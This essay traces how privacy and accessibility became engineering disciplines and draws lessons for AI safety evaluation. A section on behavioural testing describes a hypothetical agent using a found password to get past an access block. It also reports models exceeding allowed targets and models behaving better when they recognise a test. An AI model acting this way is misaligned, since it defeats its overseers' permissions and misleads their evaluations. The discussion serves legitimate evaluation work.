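# How privacy and accessibility became engineering disciplines, and what AI safety evaluation can learn from them

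## What it takes for a value to become engineering work

Privacy engineering and digital accessibility are fields of software work that grew out of claims about people's rights. Privacy here means limits on what information an organisation may collect about people and how it may use it. Accessibility means that people with disabilities can use a product, as when a screen reader reads the display aloud to a blind person. In the United States, both claims took an early official form in 1973. Congress passed the Rehabilitation Act, which banned disability discrimination in federally funded programmes, and a government advisory committee published fair information principles for computerised records. Each field now has standards, checking software, laws and professionals.

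Behavioural safety evaluation of AI is much younger than privacy or accessibility engineering. An evaluator puts an AI model or agent in a designed situation and scores what it does to see whether it behaves unsafely. (An agent is a system that uses a model to take actions, such as opening files or sending email.) Developers run many such tests, but a test can exist for years without changing what a company ships. People working on privacy and accessibility have faced that problem for decades, with mixed success, and their record is evidence about what might make safety evaluation a routine part of building AI systems.

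### Requirements that belong to no feature

Software teams mostly plan their work in features. A search box has a customer who wants it, a developer who builds it and an obvious check, which is to type a word and see what comes back. Whether an online shop protects its customers' privacy depends on the search box, the payment page, the server logs, the advertising code and the terms on which another firm stores the data. Engineers call such a quality a non-functional requirement. "Cross-cutting requirement" is a better name, since the quality depends on the whole system rather than on any one feature. The product quality model from ISO (2023), the international standards body, sorts the qualities of software under nine headings, including security and reliability. The 2023 edition added safety as a heading and split accessibility into "inclusivity" and "user assistance".

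Safe behaviour in an AI system is cross-cutting in the same way. A model that is harmless in a chat window may do damage once a developer connects it to a mailbox. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes the difference as one of timing, since a filter can stop a harmful sentence before anyone reads it but can't stop a payment that an agent has already made. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that when several models work together, safety is a property of the whole system, so the system can fail even if each model follows its rules.

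Such requirements tend to lack an owner. Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, interviewed 25 AI practitioners at one large technology company. A design manager described a voice product that was heading for launch without captions, a standard accessibility requirement. The omission caused a panic, and she said it happened because remembering captions was nobody's job. When a hardware team asked her software team who would fix an accessibility problem, her colleagues said it was not their job but a platform or hardware issue. She said it was "like a hot potato". Other problems did not fit the company's guidelines. Its accessibility guidelines covered screens and buttons in fine detail, while a central team applied broader guidelines for responsible AI. An image model that drew disabled people as angry old men in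 wheelchairs fitted neither set neatly, and staff generally had no procedure for deciding which applied. The interviewers worked for the company they studied, and 25 interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but they do show how an obvious fault may go unfixed.

An obvious test is often missing as well. One safety analyst told Moharana and colleagues that reviewers flagged an accessibility problem when it looked "particularly salient", but admitted that nobody had defined what that meant. Reviewers had not asked whether the products worked with a screen reader. The difficulty is older than AI. *Management of quality requirements in agile and rapid software development* (Behutiye, Karhapää and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 156 studies of teams that build software in short cycles. Twelve of the studies reported trouble with testing quality requirements, partly because these cut across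 functions and partly because customers find it hard to say what they would accept. Thirteen reported that short cycles left too little time, and twelve reported neglect. Only three named unclear responsibility, so the evidence for a missing owner comes more from interviews like those above than from this review. The figures count papers, and researchers may study a problem for reasons other than how often it occurs.

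A value also needs a deadline, because work that isn't tied to a launch can always wait for the next one. *The Lack of Shared Understanding of Non-Functional Requirements in Continuous Software Engineering* (Werner, Li and colleagues, 2020) examined rework at three small companies. With help from the companies' staff, the researchers searched more than 30,000 task-list entries and identified 41 pieces of rework that arose because people had misunderstood a non-functional requirement. A fast pace of change contributed to 33 of the 41, and the companies judged 78% of the misunderstandings avoidable. Because the researchers selected tasks that had already gone wrong, the study shows how neglect happens but not how often. Postponed work also tends to remain undone. According to *Early Accessibility* (2025), developers who have finished a feature seldom go back to add alt text, the short description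 that a screen reader speaks in place of an image.

### How to test a behaviour

The standard check for ordinary code is a unit test, which runs one small piece of the program with a fixed input and compares the output with the right answer. For example, a function that adds 20% tax should return 120 for an input of 100. A properly written unit test gives the same result every time it runs on unchanged code, so one failure is enough to show a fault.

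*ProbGuard* (2025) explains that an AI agent's behaviour depends on a model's partly random reasoning and on how its surroundings respond, whereas a conventional program follows a fixed path through its code. The evaluator therefore has to measure how likely the agent is to behave in a given way.

Suppose a company wants to know what its office agent does when it meets an obstacle. The evaluator builds a small imitation office with a mailbox and a shared folder, and asks the agent to total the month's travel costs from five spreadsheets. The agent doesn't have permission to open the fifth, but a note nearby contains a colleague's password. Before the first run, the evaluator writes down what counts as a pass (the agent reports that it could not open the file) and what counts as a failure (it uses the password to get around the block). A program then runs the scenario 200 times and resets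 the office to its starting state after each run. The agent stops and asks for access in some runs, and finds the note and uses the password in others.

Each run produces a log of messages and actions. A grader, which can be a person, a program or a second AI model, uses the log to mark the run as a pass or a failure. If the grader marks 14 of 200 runs as failures, the failure rate is 7%. Another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different count.

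The result depends heavily on the marking rule. If the agent used the password in nine of those 14 runs and then admitted it in its final message, an evaluator who treats a confession as a report of the obstacle would count only five failures, or 2.5%, from the same logs. The result also depends on the grader. A simple program can detect the use of a password, but it will struggle to tell whether a vague closing message admits that a file is missing. A person can tell, but would have to read 200 logs. A second model reads quickly but makes mistakes.

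OpenAI ran a test of this general kind for the launch of its GPT-6 Astra model in 2026. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the targets they were allowed to touch. With the released product's safeguards switched off, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded those limits in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

A failure rate of this sort does not forecast how often the behaviour will occur in daily use, because the evaluator deliberately built the temptation into the scenario. Anthropic made this point about its own tests of OpenAI's models, VentureBeat reported. It wanted to know which worrying actions a model would attempt if it had the chance, and set aside how likely the chance was. A low rate can also mislead because a model, unlike a tax function, may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator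 with early access to Astra, saw so much of this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, that it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests did not "provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as quoted by Transformer.

### Six mechanisms and four levels of change

Privacy and accessibility acquired their tests, owners and deadlines through a few mechanisms. A technical standard breaks the value into requirements that a product either meets or fails. The main accessibility standard for the web is the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Test tools are software that checks products against such requirements. For example, an automated checker can find every image without alt text on a page, but it cannot easily judge whether existing alt text makes sense.

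A team may ignore both unless someone outside it insists. Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes a legal duty on organisations to build data protection into their systems. *ColorA11Y* (2026) notes that Maryland now requires web content to be accessible from the start, so that disabled users need not complain and wait for a repair. A government or another large customer can also refuse to buy products that fall short of a standard. Distributors can block access to the market, as when the company that runs an app store rejects an app whose developer has not met its privacy conditions.

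The sixth mechanism is a dedicated role, such as a privacy engineer or a head of accessibility. It gives the requirement an owner, though perhaps one with little power. Accessibility staff in *The Accessibility Paradox* (2025) described a very tight budget and middle and upper managers who were hard to win over. Wong (2025) argues in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* that many obstacles to this kind of work are social and organisational, and that better tools will not remove them. He describes a designer at a business software company who objected to helping a client involved in harm to migrant families. She and a colleague put the problem in writing, but her managers hired an outside contractor, who helped the client instead.

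Whether a mechanism "worked" depends on where one looks for the change, and four levels are worth keeping apart:

- Documents. Since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 virtually every American company has adopted an antidiscrimination policy, as the sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, observes.
- Working processes. Before staff could use GPT-6 Astra internally, the model had to go through an alignment evaluation with the power to block that use, according to OpenAI's safety overview.
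- Products. The drop from 48% to zero in OpenAI's test is a change in how the model itself behaves, if the test result carries over to real use.
- Results for the people affected. Some American employers signed agreements with the government that set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities. More women and minority managers followed, according to research that Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, review.

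Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. In the same body of research, diversity training and networking programmes changed how companies worked but did little to improve the status of women and minorities. Documents are also far easier to count than results, so the changes that are measured best are often the least important.

### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what it does. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations adopt offices, policies and programmes partly because society expects them, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the structures help with the work. When the structures get in the way, as they often do, an organisation can keep them and let daily work go on separately.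 It then has a reason to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. For example, hospitals count patients treated and pay less attention to cure rates, and schools produce students regardless of what those students have learned. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, since the people involved often act in good faith and work hard to make things run. They expected decoupling to be strongest where outsiders find it difficult to judge the output. Cross-cutting requirements without an agreed test fit that description closely. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) found decoupling among AI ethics staff at technology companies.

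Edelman argues that courts can widen the gap. American civil rights law forbids discrimination in broad terms and leaves employers to work out what counts as compliance. Employers responded with grievance procedures, written policies and compliance offices, many of them largely symbolic. As these spread, lawyers and then judges came to regard them as a sign of a fair employer. Regulated organisations thus came to shape what the law meant, a process Edelman calls legal endogeneity.

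*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over those years, judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of a structure, such as a grievance procedure, that the employer had not discriminated. They did so most readily when the plaintiff had little clout, or when the case depended on something they could not observe directly, such as the employer's intent. Krieger and colleagues then found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge had accepted a structure without examining whether it worked. The pattern was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour plaintiffs. Some of this association may run the other way, because a judge who has already decided for the employer has reason to mention its grievance procedure in the opinion. It is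 harder to explain the rise in unexamined acceptance over three decades this way.

*Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman's book, argues that managers' reworking of the law is not always harmful. The agreements with goals and timetables support that view, since managers had to carry them out like any other personnel policy. Unlike a diversity workshop, they set a numerical target and a deadline, and the employer had to answer to the government for both.

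## Accessibility from civil rights law to testable guidelines, 1973 to 2008

Section 504, the part of the 1973 Rehabilitation Act that banned disability discrimination, set no numerical goal or timetable. Congress took its wording from earlier laws protecting women and minorities. In *Short History of the 504 Sit-in*, the campaigner Kitty Cone describes how judges applied it without further guidance. One court held that a bus driver who stopped and opened the doors had not discriminated against a wheelchair user. Another acknowledged that the steps kept a wheelchair user from boarding. A ban on unequal treatment is clear enough when an employer chooses between two applicants, but it doesn't specify whether a bus needs a lift.

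The Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) had to settle such questions in regulations that other federal agencies would follow. Its lawyers drafted strong regulations, but hospitals, universities and local governments objected. HEW issued no final version for four years, even after a judge ruled that it must, without setting a deadline. In 1977 the new Carter administration gave the draft to a task force that included no representatives of disabled people, and leaks suggested that the draft was getting weaker. One proposal would have let nearby universities pool their accessible courses, so a student in a wheelchair would have had to travel between campuses for a degree that other students could earn on a single campus.

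On 5 April 1977 disabled protesters began sit-ins at HEW's regional offices. The San Francisco sit-in lasted 26 days, with between 100 and 200 people inside, and HEW signed the regulations almost unchanged. Cone, who helped organise that sit-in, may overstate its influence, but the draft's prospects had been worsening until the protests began. Under the regulations, an inaccessible environment could itself count as discrimination, and an organisation might have to remove barriers or make reasonable accommodations, with the cost weighed against the right to access. This principle later made accessibility an engineering concern, because a web page without alt text excludes blind readers whatever its author intended.

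Cone concedes that the government never enforced Section 504 as it should have. A federal court overturned the public transport rules in 1980, and their measures did not return until the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which applied the same principles to private business. In Deque's *A History of Section 508 Accessibility*, a former federal employee who attended the signing recalls that the new law was generally about commerce and the built environment. It took a long time to establish that the law also covered the digital world.

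### The government as a customer

In 1986 Congress added Section 508, on access to the federal government's own technology, to the Rehabilitation Act. At first the section produced only non-binding guidelines. According to the U.S. Access Board's *Celebrating 25 Years of Section 508 Standards* (2026), amendments of August 1998 required the Board to write enforceable standards to replace them. Congress had set up this small agency in 1973 to ensure access to federal buildings. The statute, which appears in the FCC's *Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act*, gave the Board 18 months. The Board took 28 months, and the standards became enforceable in June 2001.

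By then the accessibility standards were also part of the government's purchasing rules. Section 508 requires federal agencies to buy, build and use accessible technology unless this would impose an "undue burden", and even then they must give disabled people the information in some other way. Anyone shut out can complain to the agency. The government guide *Accessibility and Section 508 Compliance* notes that the law does not apply to private companies' web pages. A software firm therefore has to meet the standards only if it wants federal contracts. But selling everyone the same version will often be cheaper than maintaining two, so a rule about federal purchases could improve products for people who never deal with a federal agency.

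Because a purchasing officer cannot easily test a whole software product, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, devised a form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT). For each requirement, the seller states whether the product meets it fully, partly or not at all, and adds a remark. The completed form is called an Accessibility Conformance Report, and sellers can now use it to report against WCAG or the European standard EN 301 549 as well as Section 508 (Roselli, 2026, *How I Evaluate an ACR (VPAT®)*). Groves, in *Why a Third Party Should Prepare Your VPAT*, calls the form "not-so voluntary" because officials typically ask for it before they buy.

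A VPAT makes a vendor's accessibility claims specific enough to test. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation*, DeLancey (2015), a librarian at Western Kentucky University, collected VPATs for 17 research databases and similar library products. Vendors claimed full compliance with 64% of the items they thought applicable and partial compliance with another 24%. She ran an automated checker on three pages of each product: the start page, a list of search results and an article. The software could check 189 of the 272 entries. In 37 of those (19.6%), it found a fault where the vendor had claimed full compliance or had marked the item as not applicable. Nine vendors claimed full compliance on alt text for images, but the checker found alt text problems in 14 of the 17 products.

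DeLancey confirmed each fault by hand, so false alarms do not explain the result. The true error rate is probably higher, because she looked at only three pages per product, left 83 entries unchecked, and never counted a claim of partial compliance as an error, however bad the page was.

A vendor could fill in the form truthfully and still leave out a barrier that no item covered. Many of the vendors delivered articles as PDF files, and a screen reader cannot read a PDF that is only a scanned image. No item on the form clearly covered PDFs, and 12 vendors did not mention them. A blind student might therefore search an accessible database easily and then reach an article that the screen reader could not read. Vendors could also write remarks without having tested their products. One wrote that its own forms "should" work with assistive technology and gave no sign of having tested them. In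 an earlier survey that DeLancey cites, 11 of 12 vendors rated their own accessibility highly, but fewer than half had tested their products with disabled users.

A buyer who accepts a VPAT without checking it resembles the judges in Edelman's research who accepted a grievance procedure without asking whether it worked. *Voluntary Product Accessibility Templates*, a more recent paper on academic libraries, argues that the form's accuracy still depends entirely on the vendor's commitment. Purchasing rules clearly changed vendors' documents and how some customers bought software. DeLancey's results for the products themselves are discouraging, since missing alt text was still common more than a decade after the federal standards took effect. But the vendors she studied sold to libraries, and companies that depended on federal contracts may have done better.

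### From checkpoints to success criteria

Meanwhile, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) was writing guidelines for web authors through its Web Accessibility Initiative. The working group started in October 1997 and published the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 1.0 in 1999. WCAG 1.0 divided its guidelines into "checkpoints", each with a priority from 1 to 3. Some checkpoints were hard to test. One specified "sufficient contrast" between text and background but gave no figure, so a designer and a critic could disagree about the same grey text and have no way to settle it.

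Urban and Burks, in *Introduction to WCAG 2.0*, complained that the initiative had "consistently failed to write measurable, testable standards". They wanted a separate standard for each web technology, such as HTML, that regulators could cite. W3C made the next version, WCAG 2.0 (2008), testable but did not tie it to particular technologies. It consists of "success criteria", statements that a page either meets or fails, which describe what the page must provide without naming the code that provides it. According to W3C's *How WCAG 2.0 Differs from WCAG 1.0*, the more precise wording made the guidelines easier to use in purchasing, regulation and contracts.

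Each criterion has a level of A (the minimum), AA or AAA (the strictest). A page conforms at AA only if it meets every A and AA criterion, so one image without alt text breaks conformance.

The contrast requirement shows how the layers fit together:

- Principle 1 is that content must be perceivable. (The other three principles are that it must be operable, understandable and robust.)
- Guideline 1.4, one of twelve, asks authors to make content easier to see and hear, which includes separating the foreground from the background. It is a goal, and nobody can test it as it stands.
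- Success criterion 1.4.3, at level AA, requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text. Conformance depends on this layer alone.
- Techniques are known ways to meet the criterion. An author can choose colours with enough contrast (technique G18), leave the browser's default colours alone (G148) or give readers a button that switches to a high-contrast version (G174).

W3C keeps the techniques for meeting the standard in separate documents, so it can add one for a new technology without revising the standard. Web authors may use other techniques if they work. W3C also publishes common failures, such as setting the text colour but no background colour, which can leave text unreadable for someone whose browser uses a dark background.

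This precision took years to reach. W3C added WCAG 2.0 to the group's work in June 2001, under a charter due to end in May 2002, but the group finished more than six years after that date. WCAG 2.1 (2018) and WCAG 2.2 (2023) built on the same structure, with 2.1 expanding coverage of mobile devices, low vision and cognitive disabilities. In 2017 the Access Board revised the Section 508 standards and adopted the A and AA criteria of WCAG 2.0, which made the contrast formula part of American purchasing law.

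### The contrast rule, worked through

A screen colour is a mixture of red, green and blue, each with a value from 0 to 255. The calculation in W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* begins by dividing each value by 255. The resulting number, c, does not rise in step with the amount of light, so the next step corrects it. If c is 0.04045 or less, the corrected value is c/12.92. Otherwise it is ((c + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4. The corrected values R, G and B then give the colour's relative luminance, which runs from 0 for black to 1 for white:

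L = 0.2126 × R + 0.7152 × G + 0.0722 × B

Green counts for most because the eye is most sensitive to it. The contrast ratio compares the lighter colour, L1, with the darker one, L2:

contrast ratio = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

The added 0.05 represents stray room light, which slightly brightens even black areas of the screen. Black text on white has a ratio of 1.05/0.05 = 21, the highest possible, and two identical colours have a ratio of 1.

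Designers write colours in base 16, so #767676 is a grey with 118 in each channel and #777777 has 119. In a grey the three channels are equal and the weights add up to 1, which means that L is simply the corrected value of any one channel. On a white background the two greys come out as follows:

| Step | #767676 | #777777 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel value divided by 255 | 0.4627 | 0.4667 |
| Relative luminance L | 0.1812 | 0.1845 |
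| 1.05 / (L + 0.05) | 4.54 | 4.48 |
| At least 4.5? | Pass | Fail |

Few readers could tell these greys apart, yet one passes and the other fails. W3C does not allow rounding up, so even 4.499 fails. The cutoff is arbitrary for colours close to it, but any person or program that applies the formula to the same two colours gets the same answer.

The 4.5 to 1 threshold builds on an older American standard for display screens, which set 3 to 1 as the minimum for people with normal vision. People with 20/40 vision, which is typical at about age 80, lose contrast sensitivity by a factor of roughly 1.5, and 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The same reasoning for 20/80 vision gives the AAA requirement of 7 to 1. W3C took the factor of 1.5 from measurements of how well eye patients could see letters, which is a different task from reading a web page on a phone. As late as May 2008, a draft of W3C's *Understanding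 WCAG 2.0* still used 5 to 1, which #767676 would have failed.

Large text, meaning at least 18 point or 14 point bold, needs a contrast ratio of only 3 to 1, because wide strokes are easier to see. Logos, decoration and inactive buttons have no contrast requirement.

### False passes and the search for a replacement

The main complaint about the contrast formula is that it passes text that some people with low vision cannot read. The developer who blogs as pawn002 built a contrast-checking tool that spread through several federal agencies, but came to think that it taught people which colours passed without teaching them why. The developer's *Safe on Paper* argues that legibility depends on the size and weight of letters as well as on brightness, and that the formula leaves both out. WCAG partly allows for them with a separate threshold for large text, but it has only those two classes,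 so a thin 10-point font and a thicker 16-point one must meet the same 4.5:1 ratio.

*Safe on Paper* cites no tests with readers, so it cannot show how common false passes are. False passes do occur, though, and W3C describes one kind. Browsers smooth the edges of letters, which can make a very thin font look much fainter than the colour specified in the code. Evaluators must use the colour in the code, so the text can pass even if its contrast on the screen is far lower than the contrast they measured. W3C encourages authors to choose thicker letters or stronger colours in such cases but does not require it.

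The best-known proposed replacement is the Accessible Perceptual Contrast Algorithm (APCA). It draws on more recent vision research and ties the required contrast to the size and weight of the letters. Unlike the WCAG 2 ratio, it also distinguishes dark text on a light background from light text on a dark one. An early version appeared in drafts of WCAG 3. Roselli (2026) reports in *WCAG3 Contrast as of April 2026* that APCA only ever had "exploratory" status, the lowest above a placeholder, and that W3C removed it from the July 2023 draft after it failed to win the working group's support in time. Many designers had mistaken it for the coming standard, and Roselli warns that anyone who follows APCA and disregards the WCAG 2 formula takes a legal risk.

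*Safe on Paper* describes the same difficulty inside government. Teams that adopted the measure it presents as better could breach the existing rules. Adding that measure to the tool meant persuading the people responsible for speed of work, liability and consistent regulation. The developer first removed other unofficial advice from the screen to show that the official text standard was unchanged. The rule's precise number had made it easy to use in purchasing and regulation, but contracts and laws now depended on that number, which made the rule hard to correct.

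WCAG 3 has not yet solved the problem. As of late 2026, W3C's draft requirement *Text contrast sufficient (minimum)* leaves the measure blank, with a note that the group expects the eventual algorithm to take account of size and weight. The larger change is to conformance. As W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction* explains, the September 2026 draft labels each core requirement by the harm a failure can cause: physical harm, risk (financial or medical, for example), barrier or friction. A site reaches tier 1 by meeting all the requirements labelled "physical harm" or "risk", tier 2 by also meeting those labelled "barrier", and tier 3, which is conformance, by meeting every core requirement. An organisation could therefore report that it had dealt with the most dangerous faults first, which it could not do with a single pass-or-fail verdict.

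Tiers 4 to 6 go beyond conformance and rely partly on "assertions". For example, an organisation may assert that it tested its transcripts with people who need them and fixed or reduced the problems they found. This addresses a gap in WCAG 2, whose criteria a company can meet without watching a disabled person use its product. But an assertion is still a self-declaration. The draft (W3C, 2026) would have the organisation publish who makes the claim and when the testing took place, but it only recommends keeping internal records of the number of users and the problems found. A customer would have little more evidence than DeLancey had with her VPATs.

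W3C's proposed *Accessibility Guidelines Working Group Charter* (2026) expects WCAG 3 to be finished or stable by the end of 2027, but the September draft says the remaining work will take "several years", and Roselli thinks 2030 is the earliest likely date. The delays to WCAG 2.0 make the later estimate more believable. W3C intends to keep WCAG 2 in force for several years after WCAG 3 is complete, and for now it advises meeting the criteria of WCAG 2.2, which retain the 4.5 threshold.

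## Privacy from fair information principles to a design doctrine, 1973 to 2013

Privacy acquired nothing like the 4.5 to 1 contrast threshold in these years. Its starting point was a short list of principles for anyone who keeps records about people. The list comes from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), the work of an advisory committee to the same department that later held up the Section 504 regulations. The committee heard more than 100 witnesses and concluded that computers were giving record systems more power over people, and people less power over the systems. It proposed five principles of fair information practice:

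- No system of personal records may be secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how an organisation uses it.
- They must be able to stop information given for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- They must be able to correct or amend the record.
- An organisation that holds personal data must make sure they are reliable enough for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

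The committee wanted Congress to apply these principles to every automated system of personal data, with criminal penalties and civil remedies for violations. *A Peek at Privacy*, from the federal standards agency NIST, recounts that the report provided a basis for the Privacy Act of 1974, but the Act set requirements for federal agencies and not for private companies. NIST published its first guidelines for carrying out the Act in 1975 under the title "Computer Security Guidelines". By its own account, it took its first steps towards treating privacy as an independent discipline only in 2014. Security keeps intruders away from a record, but it doesn't settle whether the organisation needed the record, and none of the five principles required anyone to collect less data.

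### Systems that need less data

In the early 1980s the American cryptographer David Chaum showed that some records were unnecessary. Dewitte's *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design* traces the technical side of the field to Chaum's work on anonymous messages and untraceable payments. When someone makes an ordinary card payment, the bank learns who paid whom. Chaum's "blind signature" lets a bank certify a digital coin without seeing its serial number, so the bank can stop people from spending money they don't have without learning whom they pay.

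In a toy version, the bank publishes n = 33 and e = 3 and keeps d = 7 secret. All arithmetic is modulo 33, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 33. Raising a number to the power 3 and then to the power 7 brings back the original number.

1. A customer picks a serial number, 5, and a random disguise, 2. She multiplies 5 by 2³ and gets 40, which leaves 7. She sends the bank the 7.
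2. The bank takes a dollar from her account and signs the 7 with its secret number. 7⁷ leaves 28, and the bank sends that back.
3. She divides 28 by her disguise and gets 14. This is the bank's signature on 5, because 5⁷ also leaves 14.
4. She pays a shop with the pair (5, 14). The shop checks it with the public numbers: 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5.
5. The shop deposits the pair. The bank checks the signature, makes sure that nobody has already spent coin 5, and pays the shop.

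In general, for a serial number x and a disguise r, (x · rᵉ)ᵈ = xᵈ · r, so dividing by r removes the disguise and leaves a valid signature. The bank's records show a withdrawal marked 7 and a deposit marked 5, but the bank cannot match them, because other serial numbers with other disguises would also have produced a 7. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and add a check that stops people from inventing coins.) The customer's privacy no longer depends on the bank obeying a rule about how it may use payment records.

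The name for such tools came later, in 1995, when the Dutch data protection authority and Ontario's privacy commissioner published *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies: The Path to Anonymity*. Its central idea was the "identity protector", a part of a system that separates a person's real identity from the details of what they do. For example, a laboratory might test blood samples under code numbers while a separate component holds the list of names. Dewitte cautions against treating the report as the origin of the field, because the techniques were already more than a decade old and the report dealt only with separating identity from use. Researchers soon defined privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) more broadly, as measures that reduce personal data or prevent unnecessary processing without loss of function.

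As the term broadened, it became less useful to companies deciding what to adopt. *Regulating Privacy by Design* (Rubinstein, 2011), a law professor's draft article, divides PETs into "substitutes" for legal protection and "complements" to it. Chaum's coins are a substitute, because a law on the use of payment records is hardly needed if the records don't exist. A page where customers can see and edit their data is a complement, because it helps a company follow the law while still collecting data. According to Rubinstein, businesses were eager to deploy complements but rarely built substitutes into their own products.

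### Seven principles and a resolution

Ann Cavoukian, who became Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner in 1997, wanted privacy to shape whole organisations as well as individual tools. She had used the phrase "privacy by design" since the 1990s, and in 2009 she launched it internationally as seven principles. Cavoukian, in *Privacy by Design*, explains them roughly as follows:

- Proactive not reactive: prevent invasions of privacy before they happen.
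- Privacy as the default: protect people who do nothing to protect themselves.
- Privacy embedded into design: make it part of the system's architecture and of business practice.
- Full functionality: look for designs that serve privacy and other legitimate aims together, and reject unnecessary trade-offs.
- End-to-end security: protect data from collection to destruction.
- Visibility and transparency: let outsiders verify that the system works as promised.
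- Respect for user privacy: put the individual's interests first, with clear notice and usable options.

She presented the list as an extension of fair information practices, and it goes further than the 1973 report. For example, it requires the most protective default settings available when the need for personal data is unclear.

In October 2010 the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners adopted the list at its meeting in Jerusalem. Its *Resolution on Privacy by Design* (2010) recognised the doctrine as an essential part of privacy protection, encouraged organisations to follow the principles and invited regulators to work them into policy and legislation. The resolution included only the headings of the seven principles, without the explanations. Cavoukian later wrote, in an article for Standards University, that the vote had turned privacy by design "overnight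 into an international standard".

The seven principles of Privacy by Design had no testable criteria, so they were not a standard in the sense that WCAG is. Privacy by default comes closest to being testable, since a tester can open a new account, change nothing and see what strangers can find out. It is much harder to show that a company has failed "full functionality", because the company can always describe its trade-off as necessary. Days after the resolution, Wenning forwarded the announcement to a W3C mailing list and asked, "What does 'privacy by design' mean for the Web?" (*Landmark PbD Resolution Adopted to Preserve the Future of Privacy*, 2010).

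### What should an engineer build?

Three researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven, Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz, thought the doctrine gave engineers no usable answer. An abstract of their argument in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011) calls the principles vague and says they leave many questions open for anyone building a system. Cavoukian's third principle illustrates the complaint, because its explanation begins with the statement that privacy by design is embedded into the design of systems, which is true by definition.

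"Engineering Privacy by Design" proposed starting from data minimisation, the practice of collecting and revealing as little personal data as the system's purpose allows. One of its cases was electronic road tolls that depend on when and where people drive. In the obvious design, a box in each car reports its position to the toll company, which calculates the bill and ends up with a record of every driver's movements. But the company only needs the correct total, so the box can calculate the fee itself and send only that.

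But a driver could tamper with the box, so it also sends a sealed cryptographic record of each stretch of the journey, which the driver cannot later change without detection. Roadside cameras photograph a few cars, and the company asks those drivers to unseal only the entry for that time and place. The company learns the total and a few locations its cameras had already recorded. Troncoso (2017) was still teaching the toll case years later, and described the overall goal as minimising both privacy risks and the trust people must place in others.

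An engineer can apply this method to a different product by listing which party receives which data and trying to shorten the list. But data minimisation gives the engineer no authority to reject the product's purpose. The first assumption in Troncoso's slides is a well-defined function, in this case charging people according to their driving. If an advertising company defines its function as predicting what each visitor will buy, it can argue that it needs nearly everything.

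Cavoukian accepted that turning the principles into technical requirements was hard. In her Standards University article, she wrote that the central challenge was that there was "no apparent 'one-size-fits-all' response" to specific privacy requirements. She declared 2011 the "Year of the Engineer", and in October 2012 she helped set up a committee at OASIS, an industry standards body, to write a specification for software engineers. The specification was meant to help them translate the principles into requirements and produce documents showing that they had complied.

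In their abstract, the Leuven researchers also say that there is no one way to solve the problems, and they warn against checklists that a company can tick off while the risks remain. They differed from Cavoukian in treating data minimisation as compulsory. She lists it as one of four practices under the second principle, so a company could claim to follow the doctrine because of its notices and settings while collecting as much data as before. *Privacy by Design is reformist*, a later essay, argues that this vagueness helped the doctrine enter regulation, since it forced no particular technology on anyone, but also let companies that wanted more data use the phrase as cover. I think the engineers' objection is the stronger one for anyone who has to decide whether a given product complies.

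### Two signals that companies could ignore

Industry had meanwhile tried to build privacy into the web's technology. W3C completed the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002. A website would publish its privacy policy in a machine-readable form that stated what data it collected, why, and who received them. Users would not have to read a long legal document, because their browser would compare the policy with their preferences and warn them or block cookies, the small files that let sites recognise a returning visitor.

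Microsoft's Internet Explorer was the only major browser to rely heavily on P3P. By default it blocked many cookies from outside companies, such as advertisers, unless they came with a satisfactory short version of the policy, written in codes. Companies therefore had a strong reason to send the codes but little reason to make them accurate. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) found errors in the short policies of 11,176 of the 33,139 websites it covered. Thousands of sites used the same invalid codes, which had circulated as a way to avoid the blocking. Google sent a line of text saying that it was not a P3P policy, and Internet Explorer let the cookies through because it ignored codes it didn't recognise.

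W3C had already stopped work on the next version of P3P in 2006, for lack of support from browser makers. P3P failed even though it was precise enough for software to read, because a program could check a policy's form but not whether the policy was true. Anyone who inspects a page can see that alt text is missing, but outsiders cannot see how a company uses data on its own servers. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be strongest under this condition.

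Do Not Track was much simpler. The browser added a short signal, "DNT: 1", to each request to tell the site that the user did not want to be tracked. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, endorsed the idea in December 2010. Browsers soon offered the setting, and a W3C group began to define what a site should do when it received the signal.

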